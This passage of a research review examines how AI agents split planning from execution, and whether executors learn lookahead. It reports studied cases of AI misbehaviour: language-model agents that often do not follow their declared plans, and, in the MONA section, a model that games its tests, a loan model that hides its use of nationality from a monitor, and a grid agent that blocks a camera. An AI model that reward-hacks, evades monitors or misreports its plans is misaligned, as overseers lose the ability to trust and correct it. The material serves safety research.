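The clearest comparison across model sizes comes from rhyming couplets. Ma and Rui measured how much better a probe could predict the rhyme from a model's activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the next line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew steadily from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest.

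The model's use of that information did not grow steadily. The next table shows how often a completion switched to a different rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
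| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair, but the difference between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is too large to be sampling noise. Size alone can't explain it, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters and doesn't show the effect. The reason for the difference is still unclear.

The growth was smoother for the choice between "a" and "an", and the interventions show that the planning features contribute to that choice. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn, separately for each kind of sentence, how to prepare for it. This may happen only after simpler ways of reducing the model's error have run out. That would explain why a model can plan in one task and improvise in another, and why it seems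 to have several small planning mechanisms instead of a general one.

Further training may matter as well as size. On the programming tasks, Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after it learned to follow instructions. The earlier version did equally well on the improvised steps but worse on the steps that involved planning, although it already planned to some extent. They conclude that the extra training refined an ability the model had acquired from predicting text.

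No comparable curve exists for action models. The OpenVLA study compares versions of one model with different amounts of training, and Kobayashi and colleagues' networks are small. Goal-reaching agents with deeper networks perform better on distant goals, but those experiments measured success, not lookahead.

The Gemma results show that a test on a small executor may not hold for a larger one that replaces it. A patching test at the line break would have found nothing in the 1B, 4B and 12B models, with no sign that the 27B model would behave differently. Probe results would not have reliably predicted the difference either, since they improved with size in all three families.

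## What does keeping the executor to its subgoal cost, and does training preserve the split?

An executor that ignores what comes after its subgoal can finish in a bad position for the next one. This gives designers a reason to loosen the limit to improve performance. If an agent learns from the task reward how to divide the work between setting subgoals and carrying them out, training may loosen the limit without the designers choosing to.

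### The nearest door

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates the loss with two rooms. A robot in the left room has to reach a goal in the right room, and each move earns −1. The designer defines two subtasks, "leave the left room" and "go to the goal". The upper door between the rooms is 2 moves from the goal and the lower door is 6 moves from it. Suppose the robot starts 5 moves from the upper door and 3 from the lower one:

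| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

An executor rewarded only for leaving the room quickly uses the lower door, which makes the trip two moves longer than necessary. The system is still *recursively optimal*, meaning each part maximizes its own reward given the policies of the parts below it. It is not *hierarchically optimal*, because another policy that fits the same division into subtasks would earn a higher total reward.

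Dietterich chose the weaker standard deliberately, because a subtask learned without reference to what comes next works in any context. For example, an executor that has learned to leave the left room can be used for every goal in the building.

The designer can recover the lost moves with an exit reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. Leaving by the upper door then scores −7 and leaving by the lower door −9. The executor's task still ends at the door, but its stored values now reflect the distance to the goal. These exit rewards are right for only one goal, and someone has to find them. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm that guesses the exit rewards, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy but isn't always faster than solving the undivided task. A designer can also give the subtask the relevant facts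 as inputs, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes. An executor given the robot's final destination can learn which door to use.

Both remedies give the executor information about what lies beyond its subgoal. Narrower subtasks can keep that information with the planner. If "leave by the upper door" and "leave by the lower door" are separate subtasks, the planner picks the door and the executor only has to reach it. In general, the more a subgoal specifies about the end state, the less an executor can lose by finishing in a bad one. "Reach the doorway" specifies a robot's position but not its speed or heading.

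Even with well-chosen subgoals, some loss of performance remains. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. They describe hierarchical learning as usually giving up some performance to learn from less experience.

### The cost of commitment

A planner can also lose reward by waiting for the executor to finish a subgoal. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare planners that wait with planners that choose again after every move. They divide the loss from waiting into two parts. *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from sticking to a subgoal that is no longer the best choice. *Policy suboptimality* is the loss from training the planner as if it had to wait, which can lead it to choose a worse route.

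In their example, an agent gets a reward of −1 per move and has to go round a large obstacle to reach a goal. The left-hand route takes 12 moves and the right-hand route 14. The planner always chooses between two subgoals, each exactly five squares away, and the executor takes the shortest path to the one it receives. Each route also has a special square near the start. The one on the left has a 50% chance of carrying the agent forward two squares, and the one on the right has a 50% chance of carrying it forward eight.

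A planner trained to wait takes the left-hand route, where its first subgoal lies one square past the special square. An agent that gets carried forward lands beyond the subgoal, and the executor turns back to reach it. The trip therefore takes 12 moves whether or not the agent is carried forward. If the same planner can choose again after every move, it drops the subgoal once the agent has passed it, and the agent keeps going. A trip on which the agent is carried forward then takes 10 moves, so the average is 11.

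A planner trained to choose after every move takes the right-hand route. If the special square does not carry the agent forward, the agent steps off and back on until it does, which costs two extra moves on average. It takes one move to reach the special square and five to get from the far end of the corridor to the goal, so the average trip takes 8 moves. This planner does worst of all if it has to wait. Its first subgoal is halfway along the corridor, and a lucky agent has to walk back to it. These are the four average returns:

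| How the planner was trained | Waits for each subgoal | Chooses after every move |
|---|---|---|
| To wait | −12 | −11 |
| To choose after every move | −14 | −8 |

Execution suboptimality accounts for one of the four moves that separate −12 from −8, and policy suboptimality accounts for the other three. Liu and Jing prove that these returns always come in this order in two-level systems, though some may be equal. The proof assumes a fixed executor and a planner that is optimal for the way it was trained. In systems with more levels, choosing again from the top can reduce the return, because the intermediate levels may have their own rewards.

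The executor does the same thing in all four cases, so none of the improvement requires it to plan. The planner makes the additional decisions, but its list of subgoals becomes less useful to an overseer as a result. When the agent has stepped off the special square on the right, the best planner issues a subgoal on the far side of the grid, next to the left-hand corridor. It does so only because the first move towards that subgoal leads back onto the special square. Someone reading the list would expect the agent to cross the grid, which it never does.

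The size of the effect varies in trained systems. Liu and Jing took agents trained with HAC and let the planner choose after every move, without further training. A simulated ant's success rate rose from 49 to 72 per cent in a task with random disturbances, but success rose by only two or three percentage points in three other tasks. They also tested option-critic with eight options in a slippery version of the four-rooms grid. Choosing after every move cut the average trip from 28.9 steps to 23.4, and training the planner to work this way cut it to 16.8.

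Commitment still helps during training. Agents that chose their subgoal again after every move from the start learned less well. When an executor is constantly interrupted, it rarely finishes a subgoal, and its records fill up with moves made for other subgoals. Liu and Jing therefore collect experience with commitment and drop it when the trained agent is in use.

### How learned options collapse

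Option-critic trains its options and their stopping rules on the return from the whole task, so it has no fixed subgoals to preserve the split. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that these options can degenerate. They can shrink until each lasts for a single action, or one option can run for the entire task without stopping.

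Both cases are equivalent to an agent without a hierarchy. If every option lasts for one action, the planner decides at every move. If one option never stops, the executor does everything, including any planning the task requires.

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that an agent can behave optimally by choosing single actions, so options trained only to maximise return tend to disappear in the long run.

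The way the stopping rule is trained also shortens options. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Termination Critic* that an option learns to stop wherever another option has a higher estimated value, which happens often during training and sometimes only because the estimates are noisy.

The same rule can let one option take over. Kamat and Precup's *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to the rule suppressing an option that looks worse before the agent has explored it properly. The favoured option then gets most of the practice and improves further. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, only one of option-critic's two options remained relevant. Kamat and Precup added a reward for options that behave differently from each other, and trained options to stop where their behaviour differs most. Both options then stayed in use and the agent performed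 much better, although it learned more slowly at first.

### Charging for each decision

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, tried to prevent shrinking with a *deliberation cost*. The agent pays a small charge η whenever an option stops, so training favours stopping only where another option is better by more than η. If an option continues at each step with probability κ, the average charge per step is

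(1 − γκ)η

If γ is 0.99 and η is 0.02, the charge per step is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step, about 0.002 for one that continues nine times out of ten, and 0.0002 for one that never stops.

Without the charge, the options in their Atari agents soon stopped at every step. With it, options in the maze-like game *Amidar* continued along the corridors and stopped at intersections, where the agent had to make a decision. A charge of 0.02 raised the score from 512 to 880 in *Amidar* and from 2,625 to 20,100 in *Hero*. But the results depended heavily on the settings, and one version with a smaller charge scored zero in *Hero*. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead train the stopping rule separately from the task reward, so that each option ends in a small, predictable set of states.

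The charge reflects the computation needed to run a planner. Harb and colleagues suggest that good options let an agent learn and plan faster, which gives the split a purpose that the return alone does not. However, the charge per step keeps falling as options get longer, so a planner that is slow or needs a lot of computation could push a system towards giving the executor more of the task.

### What the extra options were doing

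Option-critic performs better in the four-rooms grid when it has more options. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) traces this improvement to a fault in how each option learns, so the improvement may not be evidence that a hierarchy helps.

Training moves the stopping rule towards one that lets an option continue only if it is worth more than the best option available. But the current option is one of those available, so it can tie with the best but never beat it. If the planner and the stopping rule use the same values, every option therefore stops after one move.

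In option-critic, the planner sometimes tries an option that looks worse in order to learn about it, and the stopping rule can cut these trials short. In the worst case, the reward lost this way grows linearly with the length of training, while the loss for an agent that always stops grows only logarithmically.

Liu and Jing then forced every option to stop after one move. If extra options helped because they last for several moves, this should have removed the benefit. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal, with each attempt limited to 1,000 steps:

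| Options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop after every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The benefit barely changed, but the extra options provided backup. Option-critic's original settings turn tiny differences in estimated value into near-certain choices, so an option can lock onto the first action that looks good in a square and stop learning there. Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. In one version of the task, a typical option had locked onto a wrong action in about 59 per cent of squares, whether the agent had one option or eight. But with eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4 per cent of squares.

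More exploration fixed the fault directly. Halfway through training, Liu and Jing made some agents take a random action one time in ten, then tested them without random actions. In the version where only reaching the goal earns a reward, agents with one option needed 55.4 steps on average, compared with 306.7 for matching agents without the change. All 350 runs improved. With eight options, the change slightly increased the average, from 56.4 steps to 60.4. One option trained with more exploration therefore did as well as eight trained without it, even though the planner had no choice to make with only one option.

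With the same sparse reward, the learned stopping rule reduced the number of steps during training by 12 to 24 per cent for agents with two options, but increased it by 11 to 37 per cent for agents with eight. It had no consistent effect in versions with neural networks. More exploration let a single option succeed in those versions too. All the experiments used variants of the four-rooms grid, so they are strong evidence about option-critic but weaker evidence about hierarchies in general.

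### Where the advantage of hierarchy comes from

An earlier study, *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019), reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of hierarchical agents. It used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

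To test whether hierarchy helped agents learn from experience or only collect better experience, the researchers trained an ordinary agent alongside HIRO. This agent took 30 per cent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as it learned from rewards added up over several steps.

Nachum and colleagues also replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring. In one, control switched at random between an agent trained on the task and an agent that headed for random places. In the other, control switched among five agents that all trained on the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. They conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration.

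HIRO did better when the planner and the executor had separate networks than when they shared one network with separate outputs, which favours keeping the roles apart. The method that switched between solving the task and reaching random places also did better with separate networks.

The study did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks, and it notes that other designs may give different results. In their later overview, Klissarov and colleagues list several possible benefits besides exploration. Long behaviours can make it easier to identify which decision led to a result, and an agent can reuse them in new tasks. They also reduce the number of predictions needed to plan far ahead, so fewer errors build up.

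Exploration cannot explain every advantage of the split. HIQL learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it does not explore, yet it did much better than a basic single policy. However, a later method, SAW, needed no planner after training.

### Pressure to merge, or a faulty algorithm?

If better training keeps the roles apart without reducing performance, an earlier collapse was a failure of the algorithm. Policy necrosis is one such failure, since more exploration fixes it. The takeover by one option in Kamat and Precup's experiments is another, since the agent performed better once both options stayed in use. Neither result shows that a capable agent has to merge its planner and executor.

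Liu and Jing derive the shrinking of options from the objective itself, so more accurate values would not prevent it, and they regard the deliberation cost as a stopgap. But as options shrink, the planner makes more of the decisions and the executor has less to plan. Shrinking is therefore much less of a problem for anyone who wants a limited executor than for anyone who wants long-lasting skills.

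The two-room example is better evidence of pressure on the executor, because the loss remains even when every part has learned perfectly. An executor trained on the return from the whole task can avoid the loss by favouring the door that is better for the rest of the trip. It can do this with stored values, so the pressure is to take account of what lies beyond the subgoal, not necessarily to plan internally. None of these studies examined the inside of a network to see whether it had learned stored values or internal planning.

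If the executor's reward ends at the subgoal, training does not apply this pressure, but the designer still sees the lost performance. FeUdal Networks dropped reward hiding for this reason. A designer who wants to keep the limit can recover some of the loss by having the planner issue narrower subgoals or choose them more often, though this takes more computation.

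## Are planning and execution kept apart in current robots and language-model agents?

Many current robots and language-model agents still use one component to choose subgoals and another, the executor, to carry them out. This division usually doesn't prevent the executor from looking ahead, and some developers now even train it to predict the future.

### Executors that turn images into movements

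A common executor in robotics is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers start from a network that has learned from images and text, then train it on large collections of robot recordings. OpenVLA is one example. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, define a VLA as a function:

next H movements = f(past observations, instruction)

A VLA outputs an *action chunk*, a short series of movements. It therefore commits to several future actions at once, but by definition it doesn't have to predict their effects or compare them with alternatives. Lu, Zhai and colleagues call most VLAs "primarily reactive". That describes how developers train them and doesn't rule out lookahead in the activations. Probes of OpenVLA's activations have found some information about later scenes.

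The instruction can be a whole task, such as "clear the table", or a subgoal, such as "pick up the cup". *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a VLA by its job. It is the robot's main model if it makes the high-level decisions, and a tool if another model calls it. The same network can do either job, so we can't infer what it computes from the label "executor".

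### A language model that calls an action model

Suppose a language model runs the delivery robot and has a VLA for handling doors. In the loop Dong and colleagues describe, software gives the language model the goal, the latest observations and a record of its earlier decisions. The language model calls the VLA with the instruction "open the door", and the VLA produces the motor commands. The software then checks whether the result meets the subgoal and calls the language model again. The language model can continue, retry, replan, ask for help or stop. Training happens only in a separate improvement process, so the VLA's weights don't change while the robot works.

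This design limits the executor's role more clearly than other current designs do. The VLA runs only when called and never picks the next subgoal. The language model can also intervene between calls, which can avoid some of the drawbacks of commitment. But freezing a network preserves any lookahead it has already learned.

In other robots, the language model writes a program or sets constraints, and a conventional motion planner or solver computes the movement. The executor is therefore built to plan, using an algorithm that engineers chose and can inspect. This may satisfy a designer who objects only to hidden planning, but not one who wants no planning below the language model.

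A single model can also do both the planning and the execution. Dong and colleagues report that in 2026 evaluators had two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, issue low-level robot commands directly, without changing the models' weights. It is unclear whether the models' general training had included robot data. Frontier models are still worse at handling objects than at other tasks, but interest is growing quickly. The share of monthly robotics papers in which a general-purpose agent operates a robot, through tools, code or direct commands, rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 4.5 per cent in October.

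### Executors that predict before they move

*World-action models* add a forecast to the executor's output:

next H observations and movements = f(past observations, instruction)

Some robot systems produce a forecast and the movements together. Others first generate a picture of the future, then work out which movements would lead to it, which is called *inverse dynamics*. Lu, Zhai and colleagues note that a movement that looks sensible now may put later subgoals out of reach, as in the example of the robot that left by the wrong door.

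Such a forecast is lookahead, but not necessarily internal planning. A model that predicts only how the scene will change as the robot carries out its instruction produces one expected future, with no alternatives to compare.

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes an executor of this type and measures what the forecast contributes. One part of the network interprets the scene and the instruction. A second part predicts compact numerical descriptions of several later moments, and a third uses these predictions, the current scene and recent history to produce the movements. The developers call the second part a world model, but it isn't one in the stricter sense used by Richens and colleagues, because its inputs don't include a proposed movement.

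The developers built their system on π0.5, a VLA, and their main result compares the two. On the longest of three groups of simulated two-armed tasks, in randomised scenes, π0.5 succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and the new system 79.2 per cent. The new system also had a memory of recent observations and extra training on video, so the 11.8-point gain can't all be attributed to the forecast.

A fairer test compares two versions that had the same robot data and training budget and no video training. Forecasting made almost no difference in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the success rate was 96.28 per cent with it and 96.05 per cent without it. It helped modestly on LIBERO-Plus, which changes details such as the lighting, the layout and the robot's starting position. There, the success rate was 69.05 per cent with forecasting and 65.49 per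 cent without it.

The developers also took the full system apart:

| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.40% | 72.70% |
| Trained to forecast, but movements don't use the forecast | 96.85% | 69.81% |
| Same network, but no training to make the forecasts accurate | 96.30% | 67.56% |
| Full system with its forecasts hidden while it acts | 93.05% | not tested |

The last row works like a causal intervention and shows that the movements depend on the forecasts. But it overstates how much an executor needs them. A network trained from the start to move without using its forecasts scored only half a point lower on LIBERO, while one whose forecasts were disabled after training scored more than four points lower. Most of that larger drop probably comes from removing an input the network had learned to rely on. A designer who wants an executor without forecasts would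 do better to train one that way than to disable the forecasts later.

Forecasting also adds fairly little computation, so the overhead alone is unlikely to put developers off. The new system has 0.9 billion more parameters than π0.5 and takes about 70 milliseconds longer per inference. Its total latency is about one nineteenth that of Motus, a competing system that generates future video.

### Forecasts that exist only in training

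An executor can learn from the future without producing a forecast when it acts. In *Being-H0.7* (2026), the BeingBeyond Team places a small set of extra slots between the network's inputs and its movements. During training, the network runs in two versions side by side. One fills the slots using only the present scene, the recent past and the instruction. The other fills them with a summary of what the camera recorded next. Both learn to produce the correct movements, and a further penalty applies to the difference between their activations at the slots:

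penalty = average of (activation without the future − activation with the future)²

The first version therefore learns to infer what the later images would have shown, as far as it can from its current input. After training, the developers discard the second version. The robot generates no future images, so an overseer has no forecast to read. Finding out what the slots contain would require probes and interventions.

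A buyer or regulator who classifies executors by their outputs would see *Being-H0.7* as an ordinary vision-language-action (VLA) model, even though its developers trained it to represent the future.

### One network for subgoals and actions

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to be both planner and executor while keeping the subgoals visible. At every turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch the subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoal might stay at "find the cup" for several turns while the actions change.

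The training signal for actions also reflects the value of what comes after the subgoal. Each action's training target is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. On the subgoal's last turn, that value comes from the planning level and covers the rest of the task. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and two actions both end "find the cup" with no immediate reward. If one leaves the agent in a state worth 0.8 and the other in a state worth 0.5, their targets are 0.72 and 0.45. These values play the same role as the exit rewards in the two-room example, except that the system learns them itself.

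HiPER therefore doesn't limit the executor's reward or what it observes. The same network writes both the subgoal and the action, and it has to understand the whole task to write the subgoal.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, compared with 90.8 per cent for the best earlier method. In WebShop, a simulated shop, it reached 83.3 per cent, compared with 75.2. The gain was larger in household tasks that involve fetching two objects, where success rose from 79.2 to 95.5 per cent.

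Peng and colleagues separated the effect of writing subgoals from the effect of the new training signal, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method on which HiPER builds, reached 68.2 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 81.3 per cent when the model also had to write subgoals. HiPER, which adds the new training signal, reached 95.3 per cent, so about half of its improvement over PPO with an ordinary prompt came from writing subgoals. Writing subgoals doesn't always help, however. Another method, GRPO, did slightly worse when the model had to write them, and so did the model before any reinforcement learning.

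The model also learned to keep each subgoal for several turns, after switching often early in training. With option-critic, a model can instead end up switching options every turn or never switching.

### Two networks with one goal

*Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching, with separate networks for planning and execution. The planner, which has 8 billion parameters, reads the question and summaries of earlier searches, then writes a plan. The executor, which has 7 billion, follows the plan by alternating between reasoning and calls to search tools. If the answer looks wrong, the planner can revise the plan once.

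They train the executor first, with the planner frozen, then freeze the executor and train the planner. The executor's reward is

0.7 × correct final answer + 0.2 × successful tool use + 0.1 × correct format

The reward has no term for completing a step of the plan. The executor also receives the question and the whole plan at the start, so it knows every later subgoal. Planning and execution are physically more separate than in HiPER, since they use two sets of weights that are never trained together. But this split is a very weak limit on the executor, which has the information and the incentive to pursue the final answer by its own route.

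Across seven sets of questions about images, the executor alone averaged 44.7 per cent correct. Adding a plan from an untrained 32-billion-parameter planner raised this to 47.2. With the smaller trained planner, which could use the memory and revise, the score reached 51.0, and it rose to 53.6 when that planner kept learning during the test. Most of the gain came from using a planner that had learned from experience.

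### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

Subgoals can help an overseer only if the agent follows them. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three language models followed their own plans. Each model wrote a plan, then worked through the task one step at a time with the plan in its context. A rule-based checker counted the plan as followed if the agent's actions matched every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between.

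Agents kept their plans in 22 to 27 per cent of runs on ALFWorld, 12 to 25 per cent on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, 28 to 45 per cent on Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, and 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena, another web benchmark. They kept long plans least often. In ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B kept half of its plans with four or five steps, one in twenty of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

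These figures are rough. The checker's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other little better, at 0.35. The checker also counts some sensible departures as broken plans, such as when an agent that planned to search the cupboard for a cup skips that step because it sees the cup on the table.

The difference hardly matters to an overseer, since the list is wrong either way. How convincing a plan looked was also a poor predictor of success. In ALFWorld, a judge model's rating of a plan had a correlation of at most 0.18 with success on the task.

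Software can enforce the order. In one arrangement that Oota and colleagues tested, an orchestrator breaks the task into subgoals and hands them to workers one by one. The table shows success rates for the same models with and without this structure:

| Benchmark and model | One agent, no plan | One agent with its own plan | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44% | 48% | 84% |
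| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 54% | 54% | 71% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4 | 11% | 15% | 60% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 18% | 22% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4 | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Writing a plan and leaving the agent to follow it helped little, but enforcing the plan's structure helped a lot. This gives developers a reason unrelated to oversight to keep planning and execution separate. The enforcement covers the order of the subgoals, but each worker is still a full language model that can reason freely about the subgoal it receives.

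### Does the split matter less as models improve?

Developers will have less reason to keep a separate planner if stronger models gain less from it, and the little evidence there is suggests they do. Qiao and colleagues replaced their small executor with three commercial models and gave each one their planner and memory. On LiveVQA, a set of questions about images, GPT-5.4 gained 8.9 points, Gemini 3 Flash gained 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1.8. The gains followed the same order on a text-only set. Qiao and colleagues report that the models that were stronger to begin with gained less.

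The results of Oota and colleagues show a similar pattern. In both benchmarks in the table above, the better a model did with its own plan, the fewer points it gained from the orchestrator. The other two benchmarks don't show this. Three models per comparison are too few to be conclusive, and a model that already scores well has less room to improve. Stronger models still gained something in nearly every case.

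None of this tests whether the split becomes useless on harder tasks. With a better model, a separate planner may no longer help with six-step errands but still help with projects that last for days.

### Foresight added on purpose

All of these developers chose how much planning or prediction to build into the part that acts. Google DeepMind did the same with Gemini Robotics 1.5, an action model that writes out its own reasoning. These choices are evidence of what developers want from executors. The Sokoban agent is a different kind of evidence, because it learned to form routes without a built-in planner.

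How hard developers have to work to give a model foresight is weak evidence about whether it would develop without their trying. The BeingBeyond Team argues that training on movements alone doesn't guarantee foresight, since the slots in *Being-H0.7* might capture only shallow cues that are good enough for the next movement. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, found a related problem when they trained a 2-billion-parameter language-model agent to write a short forecast before each action, along with its chance of success. When they taught this only in the last stages of training, the agent's forecasts were plausible but often wrong.

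To fix this, they inserted forecasts into the recordings used in an earlier and much larger stage of training. Later, they rewarded the agent when events it had predicted came true and when its confidence matched the result. For a stated confidence q between 0 and 1, the confidence reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the final answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong. An agent that states 80 per cent confidence therefore receives 0.96 for a correct answer and −0.64 for a wrong one.

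These are the average scores on seven sets of search questions:

| Forecasts in the earlier training | Writes forecasts when acting | Rewards for good forecasts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.1 |
| No | Yes | No | 47.0 |
| Yes | No | No | 45.2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 49.1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 50.6 |

The most informative result is in the third row, where an agent that had trained on forecasts but didn't write any did no better than one that had never seen them. The benefit seems to depend on producing the forecast when the agent acts, which is closer to planning than to cached habits. However, the agent describes and scores only one future before acting, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it compares alternatives.

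So in a small language model, useful foresight took deliberate training, and imitating its form was not enough. This is weak evidence against the idea that any capable executor will learn foresight without being trained to, because Zhang and colleagues measured forecasts that the agent wrote down. An agent that wrote none could still have been looking ahead in its activations, and they didn't probe for that.

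## Can training or architecture prevent an executor from planning?

The Sokoban agent learned to form routes although nobody trained it to plan, so leaving planning out of the training isn't enough to prevent it. A designer can also change what training rewards, restrict what the executor observes or computes, freeze its weights, or inspect the finished network. Most of these measures limit what planning would be useful for, but only tight limits on computation rule out planning itself.

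### Rewarding one step at a time

The most developed training method is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise the expected value of

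R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

MONA trains it to maximise

R₁ + A₁

Here A₁ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes the estimate without observing the action's consequences. Later rewards no longer affect earlier actions, so all the foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a short program and then the program itself. It was rewarded first for tests that were valid and correct, however little they covered, and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that made the second step easy. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order,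 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It received less training reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second experiment, the model reviewed loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, which it could do only by using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties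 stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than Welsh ones and to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score did not change.

The third experiment used a 16-square grid in which an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that agents given ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

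The approval on this grid came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which few real overseers would have. Heath replaced it with classifiers that learned to recognise intended behaviour from examples. The best version never used the camera trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. It is therefore still unclear whether learned approval is both safe and useful.

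### Foresight inside a step

Farquhar and colleagues use a simplified causal model to prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control only the state and rewards of its present step, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control those of all later steps. How this result applies to an executor depends on what counts as a step. They recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

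If the delivery robot's whole trip to the doorway counts as one step, MONA removes the reward for preparing for the lift, but the executor can still compare routes to the doorway. Similarly, MONA would not prevent the model in the programming experiment from cheating within its second step by writing code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer.

If each move counts as a step, the overseer's approval has to guide the robot around the wall. An overseer who knows the floor might score each move by the value of the square it leads to. From the starting square, "up" would score 0.66 and "down" 0.53. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval of this kind produces an optimal policy for the original task. In that case, the overseer has done the planning in advance. But on an unfamiliar floor, the executor has to predict which moves the overseer would approve, and it might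 do so by working out the route itself, much as Leela's network looks ahead to predict the results of a search. Farquhar and colleagues did not probe the networks in their MONA experiments for lookahead.

MONA does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour either. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that considers only its next reward earns the best possible total, 91, while an agent that considers two rewards earns −91. A policy that looks good in the short term can therefore serve a long-term end, even an undesirable one, by chance. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for reward hacks.

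An agent trained with MONA also fails to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" says the method probably could not have produced move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled expert players at first. The paper does not recommend MONA for today's systems, where monitoring and corrections usually suffice. It argues for using MONA in future systems whose reward hacks nobody can detect, because MONA removes the incentive for a multi-step hack whether or not the overseer would recognise it.

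### Shortening the horizon

A lower discount factor is a milder version of the same restraint. If a reward of 1 arrived at every step, the return would be 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Researchers often use this number as the agent's *effective horizon*. The last column of the table shows how long an agent would wait for a reward of 10 instead of taking a reward of 1 at once:

| Discount factor (γ) | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 20 steps later | Longest wait for a tenfold reward |
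|---|---|---|---|
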